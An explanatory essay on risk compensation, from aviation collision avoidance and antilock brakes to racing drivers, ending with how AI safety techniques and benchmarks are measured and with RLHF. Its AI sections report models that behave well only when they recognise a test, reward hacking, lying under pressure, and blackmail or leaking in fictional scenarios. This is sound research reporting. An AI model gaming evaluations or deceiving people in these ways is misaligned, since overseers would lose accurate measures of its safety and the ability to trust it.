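Collision avoidance took much longer. Work began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. By the early 1970s several manufacturers had systems that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines agreed that these systems would produce too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports. They would also have protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment, much as a railway's brakes worked only if other owners' cars had them too.

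The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) solved the second problem by using transponders, the radios that most aircraft already carried to identify themselves to air traffic controllers. TCAS sends a signal to nearby transponders and calculates each aircraft's range and altitude from the replies, according to the FAA's guide to the system. It then divides the range by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft meet. For two airliners ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that time is 40 seconds.

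TCAS first alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, TCAS II, the version for large airliners, displays an instruction, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that the crews don't both climb.

A collision over San Diego in 1978 sped up the FAA's work, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Congress passed a law the next year, and the FAA required TCAS II on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. Congress extended the original deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993. Unnecessary alarms were still a problem, so engineers revised the software in 1993 and again later in the decade.

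FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90%, even after counting the few it would cause. Evidence from actual collisions is weaker. Aviation Today (April 2002) wrote that no commercial aircraft had been in a midair collision since TCAS came into wide use. That overlooks a 1996 collision near Delhi that killed 349 people, in which neither aircraft had TCAS.

The American record is also too short to prove much. The San Diego and Cerritos disasters were eight years apart. If such collisions happened at random about once every eight years, the chance of having none between the end of 1993 and April 2002 would be roughly one in three.

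Three months after the article appeared, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS was directing them to climb.

Neither warning system did much to help airlines sell more flights. Flying grew after 1974 mostly for other reasons, so nearly all of the reduction in risk per flight led to fewer crashes than there would otherwise have been. The blind-flying instruments, by contrast, made some of the traffic possible.

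The rules helped preserve the safety gain from TCAS. The FAA's guide requires air traffic procedures to be safe without TCAS, so controllers may not use it as a reason to space aircraft more closely. Some pilots misused the system, occasionally changing course based on the TCAS traffic display alone, without seeing the other aircraft.

### How much compulsion each needed

Airlines bought the instruments to keep to their schedules, whereas the warning systems reached the whole fleet only after disasters and federal orders. Still, the government was involved in blind flying from the start. A 1926 law directed the Secretary of Commerce to build and run navigation aids, and the National Bureau of Standards developed the radio beacons that Doolittle used. Johnson concludes in *Blind Flying on the Beam Aeronautical Communication, Navigation and Surveillance* that the government sponsored both the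 development of these technologies and their use. An airline had good reason to buy a gyroscope for its own cockpit but little reason to build a beacon that its rivals could follow for free.

The government also began requiring instrument skills early. From January 1933, pilots on scheduled interstate passenger flights had to pass a test that included flying by instruments alone, according to an official chronology reproduced by aiREFORM. The rule took effect little more than three years after Doolittle's flight, a shorter delay than for collision avoidance.

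Private owners are a better test of voluntary demand, because few rules applied to them. Bryan and colleagues were baffled by businessmen who spent thousands of dollars on a full instrument panel and an autopilot but would not pay for lessons in using them. The equipment seemed to let owners fly more, whereas the training took time and might have shown them how dangerous it was to fly in cloud. Some professional pilots also lacked the training. The pilot in the 1959 crash that killed the singer Buddy Holly had no instrument rating, and AOPA's *Flying blind* reports that the FAA has since required one for commercial pilots on most flights.

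Operators also adopted some warning systems voluntarily. Many business jets and some helicopters carry TCAS II although no American rule requires them to. Piedmont, United and Northwest flew trial versions on scheduled services. Unsolved engineering problems caused much of the long delay before the 1987 law, so the length of the delay doesn't show how reluctant the airlines were.

The original rule was based on the number of passenger seats, so it left out cargo airlines. By 2002 the FAA was proposing to require them to fit TCAS II, but the carriers argued that a newer technology called ADS-B would prevent collisions better. With ADS-B, each aircraft broadcasts its position, and a receiver known as ADS-B In can show nearby traffic to the crew.

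More than 20 years later, many airliners still lacked that receiver. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS doesn't give instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground, and the jet had no ADS-B In, which federal accident investigators had recommended for years. In November 2026 congressional negotiators agreed to require it in airliners and other civilian aircraft, according to Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). They had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft or passed the bill.

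## Antilock brakes, stability control and racing cars

In mines, railways and airlines, the main evidence of how people responded to a safety device comes from changes in accidents and traffic. Road safety researchers have better evidence, because they have put similar drivers in cars with and without a device and watched how they drove.

In an emergency, most drivers brake too hard and lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead no matter how the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer.

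### Taxis in Munich

Few cars had antilock brakes in the early 1980s, which made a fair comparison possible. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without them. The experiment tested the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, so better brakes can't reduce accidents for long.

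The cabs had 747 accidents between 1981 and 1983. Cabs with ABS had slightly more than their share, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Their drivers were at fault somewhat less often, but had more accidents that other people caused.

In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied the cab drivers' behavior. Sensors recorded more very hard braking in the cabs with ABS. Observers also rode in the cabs without knowing which ones had ABS. They reported that the ABS drivers took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers offset the benefit of ABS, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

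The accident count is less decisive than it looks. According to TRL, a British transport research laboratory, earlier research had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would cut serious accidents in Germany by 10 to 15%. If the two groups drove equal distances and ABS prevented one accident in ten, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no benefit among 747 accidents. The behavioural evidence is stronger, but it dates from at least two years after the accidents it is meant to explain. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they drive all day in all weathers, so they soon learn what their brakes can do, and they earn more by finishing trips faster.

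*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997) found a similar change in behaviour in video of 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead more closely, but airbags made no such difference. Taxis with ABS were no faster, though dense traffic may have prevented drivers from choosing their speed. ABS was not randomly assigned, so the drivers who had it may have differed in other ways.

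### Antilock brakes in ordinary cars

ABS did very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), an evaluation for the road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that American engineers made 494 emergency stops with ABS on and no car skidded sideways. ABS shortened stops by 14% on wet roads but only 5% on dry concrete. On gravel it lengthened them by 28%, because locked wheels push up a heap of stones that slows the car.

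In 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for 1992 car models that had ABS with claims for the 1991 versions, which did not. It found almost no difference, though many of the claims came from low-speed collisions that ABS was unlikely to prevent.

NHTSA's first study of fatal crashes, covering 1989 to 1993, found large effects that nearly cancelled out. With ABS, fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27%. But fatal crashes in which a car left the road rose by 28%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later found the same increase.

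One possible explanation was risk compensation, since drivers might take bends faster if they trusted their brakes. Another was that some drivers lifted their foot when ABS made the pedal vibrate, or pumped the pedal as they would have with ordinary brakes. A third was that ABS keeps the steering working, so a driver who panics and turns the wheel sharply while braking may veer off the road instead of sliding straight ahead.

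NHTSA tested these explanations with a driving simulator and by tracking volunteers on the road, and found little evidence that ABS made people drive more aggressively. Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase in crashes was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Between 1993 and 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with ABS had 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared.

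Kahane and Dang's own analysis of 1995 to 2007 found a 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars. The increase was still statistically significant, and they could not convincingly explain it. The fall from 28% suggests that drivers' unfamiliarity with the brakes caused much of the early problem, since risk compensation would more likely have grown as drivers learned to trust them.

The study's method could miss one kind of compensation, however. It compared crashes that ABS might affect with crashes that ABS could hardly affect, such as being hit while parked. If people with better brakes drove more, both numbers would rise and the ratio might not change. The study is therefore a better measure of risk per mile than of total risk.

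### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) builds on ABS. Its sensors measure the speed of each wheel, the angle of the steering wheel, how fast the car is rotating and how hard it is being pushed sideways. A computer compares the course the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the car starts to skid, the computer brakes one or more wheels separately, or reduces engine power, to bring it back on course. It can do this before the driver notices anything wrong, even if the driver isn't braking.

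The table gives Kahane and Dang's estimates for ABS and NHTSA's 2007 estimates for adding ESC to a vehicle that already had ABS. Light trucks include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles.

| Type of crash | Effect of ABS | Effect of adding ESC | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, all reported crashes | −6% | −8% | −14% |
| Cars, all fatal crashes | −1% | −14% | −15% |
| Cars, fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | −36% | −30% |
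| Light trucks, all fatal crashes | +1% | −28% | −27% |
| Light trucks, fatal run-off-road crashes | +6% | −70% | −68% |

In a 2011 update, NHTSA estimated that ESC cut fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks. The estimated reductions in fatal impacts with fixed objects, such as trees, were 47% and 45%.

Mercedes-Benz introduced ESC in 1997, and by the 2007 model year 22% of new cars and 53% of new light trucks in the United States had it. In April 2007 NHTSA issued a rule that phased in an ESC requirement from the 2009 model year and has covered every new light vehicle since the 2012 model year. NHTSA had also considered requiring ABS, but shelved the idea in 1996 because of disappointing crash data. ESC needs the parts of an antilock system, so the 2007 rule in effect required ABS as well.

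These estimates already include any change in how people drove, so they don't measure risk compensation separately, but they do limit how large it could have been. No device could cut fatal run-off-road crashes by more than 100%, so riskier driving can have cancelled at most 30% of the potential benefit in these crashes for light trucks and 64% for cars. Drivers also don't seem to have passed the danger on to others, since fatal collisions with other vehicles in which they were at fault fell too.

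### What drivers can use and what they notice

In 1990 a group of experts convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out when drivers are likely to adapt to a change in their vehicles. Their criteria may explain why taxi drivers used the benefit of ABS to drive harder, while motorists seem to have kept most of the benefit of ESC. According to Pfafferott's summary in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, drivers adapt only if they know about the change and can act on it. They adapt more if they get immediate feedback, feel safer, gain more freedom in how they drive, or can use the improvement for performance or excitement.

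ABS meets most of these conditions for a taxi driver, who can feel it working and can use it to follow more closely or brake later. ESC usually does nothing until the car is about to skid, so most drivers rarely notice it. When it activates, it slows the car, which takes away some of the speed a more aggressive driver wanted. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it with a randomised trial of ESC like the one in Munich.

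Seat belts also fit this pattern, because a belt gives an ordinary driver no extra control, and most drivers crash too rarely to learn from experience how much it helps. In Britain, John Adams, a supporter of Wilde's theory, warned Parliament that belted motorists would endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament asked for a study to accompany the seat belt law, and two years later the study found that his fears had not come true.

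### Peltzman's claim

Adams's worry resembled a 1975 argument by the economist Sam Peltzman. Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had saved occupants' lives but that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the gain. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, his tentative explanation was that people drove more "intensely" once a crash was less likely to kill them. Economists still call risk compensation the Peltzman effect.

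Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted this with studies finding that seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths. Peltzman had relied on trends in published death totals, which mix new cars with old ones and can't show whether anyone drove differently. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) observes that nearly all later tests were also indirect. Some compared engineers' predictions with the smaller improvements that followed, but the engineers might simply have been too optimistic.

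Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, used records of individual drivers instead. After accounting for cautious people being more likely to buy airbags and ABS, they found that neither significantly reduced collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers were exchanging safety for faster trips. However, a benefit as small as the 6% that Kahane and Dang found for ABS would be easy to miss without a very large sample.

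### Racing drivers

NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, avoids several of these problems. The cars are similar, the drivers are all skilled, races are rarely run in the wet, and nobody can opt out of the safety equipment, as Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out. Sobel and Nesbit used results and accident reports from 1972 to 1993 to study how drivers responded as their cars became safer (*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, 2007). Sobel told Insurance Journal that this amounted to comparing the same drivers on the same tracks (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

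Sobel and Nesbit measured recklessness by counting accidents and cautions, which are periods when officials slow the race because of danger on the track. Safer cars led to more accidents but fewer total injuries, so the drivers' added recklessness offset only part of the safety improvement.

*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) studied a single rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Other changes to cars and tracks around the same time might explain part of the increase.

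Andrew Maness used 662 races between 1994 and 2013 to estimate how much drivers offset safety improvements. He found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If that means each crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver but crashes are 3.8% more common, injuries still fall by about 6.6%, and drivers offset roughly a third of the benefit. Formula One drivers may once have offset all of it. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

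Racing drivers have more reason to respond because a little extra speed can easily decide a race. A 500-mile race at 150 miles an hour lasts 12,000 seconds, so a driver who goes 0.1% faster finishes 12 seconds earlier. A commuter who does the same on a half-hour journey saves less than two seconds. In the terms of *Notes on risk compensation*, racing drivers are far from their upper limit, while most commuters are near it. But if every racing driver takes more risk, there is still only one winner, so they gain very little as a group.

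This also explains why the head-and-neck restraint changed behaviour when seat belts apparently did not, even though the restraint doesn't make a car faster. Fear of injury limits how closely racing drivers will race, so a driver who becomes less afraid can finish higher. Drivers also see crashes often enough to notice that people are walking away from them.

### From drivers to firms

ESC and the head-and-neck restraint were both effectiveness gains. Drivers cannot brake one wheel at a time themselves, and being careful does not protect the neck as well as the restraint does in a crash at racing speed. Racing drivers offset part of the gain from the restraint, while light-truck drivers can have offset little of the gain from ESC in the crashes it was meant to prevent. The offset therefore depends not only on the kind of progress but also on whether drivers notice the improvement and can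 turn it into something they value.

ABS made braking more effective on wet roads, and it was also performance-enhancing, since buyers wanted the extra control. From 1994 onwards, at least 55% of new American cars had it, although no law required it. The average price it added to a car then fell from about $598 in the 1988 to 1990 model years (in 2002 dollars) to $382 by the mid-2000s (in 2006 dollars). Adjusting for inflation between 2002 and 2006 makes the fall slightly larger. The lower price did not make the brakes work better, so it mainly affected how many cars had ABS.

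An AI company resembles a racing driver more than a commuter. It competes with rivals and can turn better safety into a more capable product. Its engineers will also notice safety improvements because they test for them. But a racing driver risks his own life, while an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so the company may have less caution to give up when safety improves.

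Companies also set their employees' incentives to take risks. *Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) describes an employer whose bonus for driving without accidents cut its accident costs to less than a third. After the first three years of the experiment, the Munich taxi company made drivers pay part of the repair bill and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents then fell sharply among cabs both with and without antilock brakes.

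## Measuring which kind of progress a technique makes

Road safety researchers compared similar cars with and without antilock brakes. AI researchers can make a cleaner comparison, because they can add a safety technique to a model and change nothing else. They test whether the technique reduces cost by holding the safety level fixed and measuring the cost of reaching it. They test whether it is more effective by raising spending until safety stops improving and recording the level reached. They test whether it enhances performance by holding safety effort fixed and measuring how well the model does its ordinary work.

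In an invented example, a developer's current method reduces a model's failure rate to 1% at a cost of 10, and no amount of spending reduces it below 0.5%. The model scores 70 on a test of ordinary tasks. Technique A reaches 1% at a cost of 6, so it is a cost reduction. Technique B lowers the minimum failure rate to 0.1%, so it is an effectiveness gain. Technique C changes neither the cost of reaching 1% nor the minimum failure rate, but it raises the task score to 73, so it is performance-enhancing. The other figures in the table are calculated by assuming the curve from the first worked example, s = m(1 − e^(−x/c)).

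| Method | Cost of reaching 1% | Failure rate at a cost of 10 | Lowest failure rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present method | 10 | 1.00% | 0.5% | 70 |
| Technique A | 6 | 0.51% | 0.5% | 70 |
| Technique B | 8.9 | 0.60% | 0.1% | 70 |
| Technique C | 10 | 1.00% | 0.5% | 73 |

A single test can be misleading. A team that measured only cost would call B a small cost reduction. A team with a budget of 10 would conclude that A is safer than B. B's advantage appears only at higher spending. At a cost of 20, A's failure rate is still 0.50%, while B's has fallen to 0.10%.

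Classifying C also requires testing the same model without any safety method. If the unprotected model scores 75, the present method lowers the score by five points and C lowers it by two, so C is a cost reduction. If the unprotected model scores 70, C raises the score by three points and is performance-enhancing safety. The gain must also come from the safety method itself. A change that adds three points to any model and does nothing for safety is ordinary capability research.

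### What counts as a cost

The cost test requires a single figure, but making a model safer can reduce its performance, use development resources or delay its deployment. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike calls these performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power the aligned model needs at run time to recover that ability. If the model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% by the same calculation, though Leike puts it at 40%. The method also applies to technique C. If the present model needs two attempts at each task to get from 70 to 73, C halves the computing power needed for that score.

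Development taxes cover researchers' time, human feedback and computing power for training. Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, an early assistant OpenAI made from its GPT-3 model, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thinks a model ten times larger would have needed about the same effort, so this tax should shrink as a share of the total as models get more expensive.

The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between pretraining a model and having a version that is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, the delay was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code.

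*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready no later. Which of these matters depends on how the race unfolds. If the first system to pass some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains control of the future, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI systems instead take over the economy over decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

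A technique's classification can therefore change with the setting. If technique A saves money but delays release by three months, it makes safety cheaper in the gradual case but more expensive in the sudden one.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Outsiders can seldom run these tests, because they would have to train several versions of a model. They usually have only finished models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

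They took scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 tests for chat models and 78.3% for base models. Each model's capability score was its value on this combination.

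For each safety benchmark, the researchers compared the ranking of models by safety with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives results for chat models, and a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | 0.62 and 0.79 |
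| Recognising what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Coping with altered or deliberately tricky text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating users' opinions back to them | −0.67 |
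| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability that strongly or almost that strongly. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, and that designers should look for safety properties that have a low correlation with capability. They also want developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved by more than general capability would explain.

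How a benchmark scores answers can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score contains an extra term that improves with accuracy. It may still work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, as the three tests above would do. But Ren and colleagues don't trust researchers to keep the model fixed, because earlier conventions of this kind broke down once a benchmark became popular.

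### What a correlation can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show what any technique does. Suppose capability has no effect on safety, but a company gives its old, weak model little safety training and its new, strong model a great deal. The new model will score higher on both safety and capability, so the two scores will correlate. A commenter raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post summarising the study. The post's lead author agreed that the correlations aren't causal, but defended them as a starting point for guessing which safety problems will persist as models grow.

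A correlation between rankings can also miss a successful technique. If a new method halves every model's failure rate, the models stay in the same order and the correlation doesn't change.

The same difficulty affects capability scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component captures about half of the variation in a newer and more varied set of benchmarks. It offers two explanations, which would produce much the same scores. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may work separately on every skill that customers want.

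A high correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is bad, either. The benchmark might be measuring capability rather than safety, but developers might also be doing more safety work on their best models, or the same improvement might be increasing both safety and capability. The last case is performance-enhancing safety (a negative θ in Jensen and colleagues' model). adamk and colleagues would welcome it, and describe the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability.

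*The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should improve as developers give them more computing power. One of its examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer debate should give more confidence that they are being honest. If such methods worked, safety scores would rise with computing power, so even a good safety benchmark would look suspicious by the standard of *Safetywashing*.

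An experiment on a single model can separate some of these explanations. If adding a technique raises both the safety score and the task score, the technique enhances performance, to the extent that the two scores are reliable. If the safety score rises when the developer adds capability but does no safety work, the added capability may have made the model safer, or the benchmark may only measure capability. Distinguishing between these requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as whether incidents among users fell.

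Results for particular techniques can differ sharply from the trend across models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than growth in general capability would predict. Changing agents' instructions is cheaper but had less effect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that it cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10% on four benchmarks.

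### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the main finding of *Safetywashing*, that many safety benchmarks track capability, but disagree about how strongly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

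One of their examples is BBQ, a bias test. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model, so a reported fall in bias may partly reflect better reasoning.

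Truthfulness similarly divides into accuracy and honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally and then pressured them to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Simple interventions still made models somewhat more honest.

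*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 60% of the variation. That factor had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's capability index, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.10 between its safety scores and users' ratings of the models. The two studies used different models, tests and measures of capability.

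Petrova and Burden warn that their factor may exist only because developers train for many good behaviours at once. Capability doesn't seem to explain the whole factor. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) removed the effect of capability from a set of alignment tests and found that one component still explained 28.8% of the remaining variation, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance.

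Small samples explain some of the disagreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent tradeoff between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. More capable models were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but this link weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on the developer. This is consistent with developers' choices mattering a good deal, although the study can't identify which choices.

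Among newer models, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) finds little safety gain from capability. It tests how well models apply abstract human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol has the highest capability score, more than a point above Kimi K2.6's, but its harm-avoidance score is only slightly higher than Kimi's.

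### Why ceilings are the hardest to measure

A developer can measure cost and task performance with reasonable precision. Measuring the lowest failure rate a technique can reach is much harder, because there are few failures to count. Suppose a team tests the present method and technique B 500 times each, spending enough on each to reach its lowest failure rate. The present method, with a failure rate of 0.5%, has an 8% chance of having no failures. B, with a rate of 0.1%, still has a 39% chance of failing at least once. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, it needs about three million.

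The tests must also resemble how the system will be used. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates, which don't measure the probability of harm in the real world. For example, Claude 3 Haiku complied with 4.9% of hateful test requests and 2.2% of those about self-harm, about twice the rate. But users make hateful requests more often, so the expected number of harmful answers is about six times as high for hateful requests as for those about self-harm.

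Unknown kinds of failure are a bigger gap. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 covered only risks researchers already understood, and two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. A measured minimum leaves out any failure nobody thought to test for.

Scores can also stop improving because the test questions are too easy for current models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a suite that compares models. On three of them the average pass rate was 92 to 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Those three sets can no longer show whether a new technique raises the safety ceiling.

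The fourth set, HarmBench, still distinguishes between the models, with an average pass rate of 67%. But it mixes several abilities, and about a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text. A technique could therefore raise the score by making a model refuse to reproduce song lyrics, without making it more likely to refuse to help with a weapon.

A ceiling can look higher than it is if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time in ordinary use, but recognises four out of five tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1%. A technique that only taught models to recognise tests would then look the same as technique B.

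Researchers try to prevent this by making tests realistic. For MASK, Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" because these might reveal that the scenario was a test. People rated a sample of Petrova and Burden's scenarios 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility on average. But a model may recognize a scenario as a test even if people find it plausible.

Some risks can't appear until systems become more capable. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would pass almost any test of whether it helps to design weapons, because it isn't capable of doing so. Testing a safeguard on GPT-2 therefore wouldn't show how well it works on a model that is capable. Leike expects current alignment techniques to stop working at some point, particularly when models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

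A developer can try a technique on increasingly large models and check whether the minimum failure rate rises, but it must then extrapolate beyond its largest model, and the trend can reverse. On TruthfulQA, scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, and then rose in even larger models.

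## Training language models on human preferences

Preference training, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the leading example of performance-enhancing safety in AI. It made language models more useful and less prone to producing falsehoods and abuse. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published detailed comparisons of models with and without it.

### How the method works

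A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

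First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z as

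1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%.

In the last step, the model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalised the model for drifting too far from the version trained in the first step. Without that penalty, a model can learn to give answers that score well but people would not like, which is a form of reward hacking.

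The scores reflect the judgement of a small group of contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions and agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no preference training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Leike's higher estimate of the cost also covers people's time.

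The safety gains were less consistent. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but without that request it was no better, and when asked to be toxic it was much worse. It also usually followed harmful instructions, because Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first during training. Much of the improvement was in following instructions, which makes a model safer only if its user means well.

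RLHF also lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension, translation and choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the last step of training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still scored lower on translation and reading comprehension. Customers may hardly have noticed the loss, since more than half of their prompts asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing, and only about 18% were the question-answering or classification tasks that benchmarks typically test.

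Alignment training seemed to reduce the performance of larger models less. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Anthropic then applied RLHF to models of different sizes (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Small models did worse on a wide range of tests afterwards. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when a test gave them no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could therefore be misleading.

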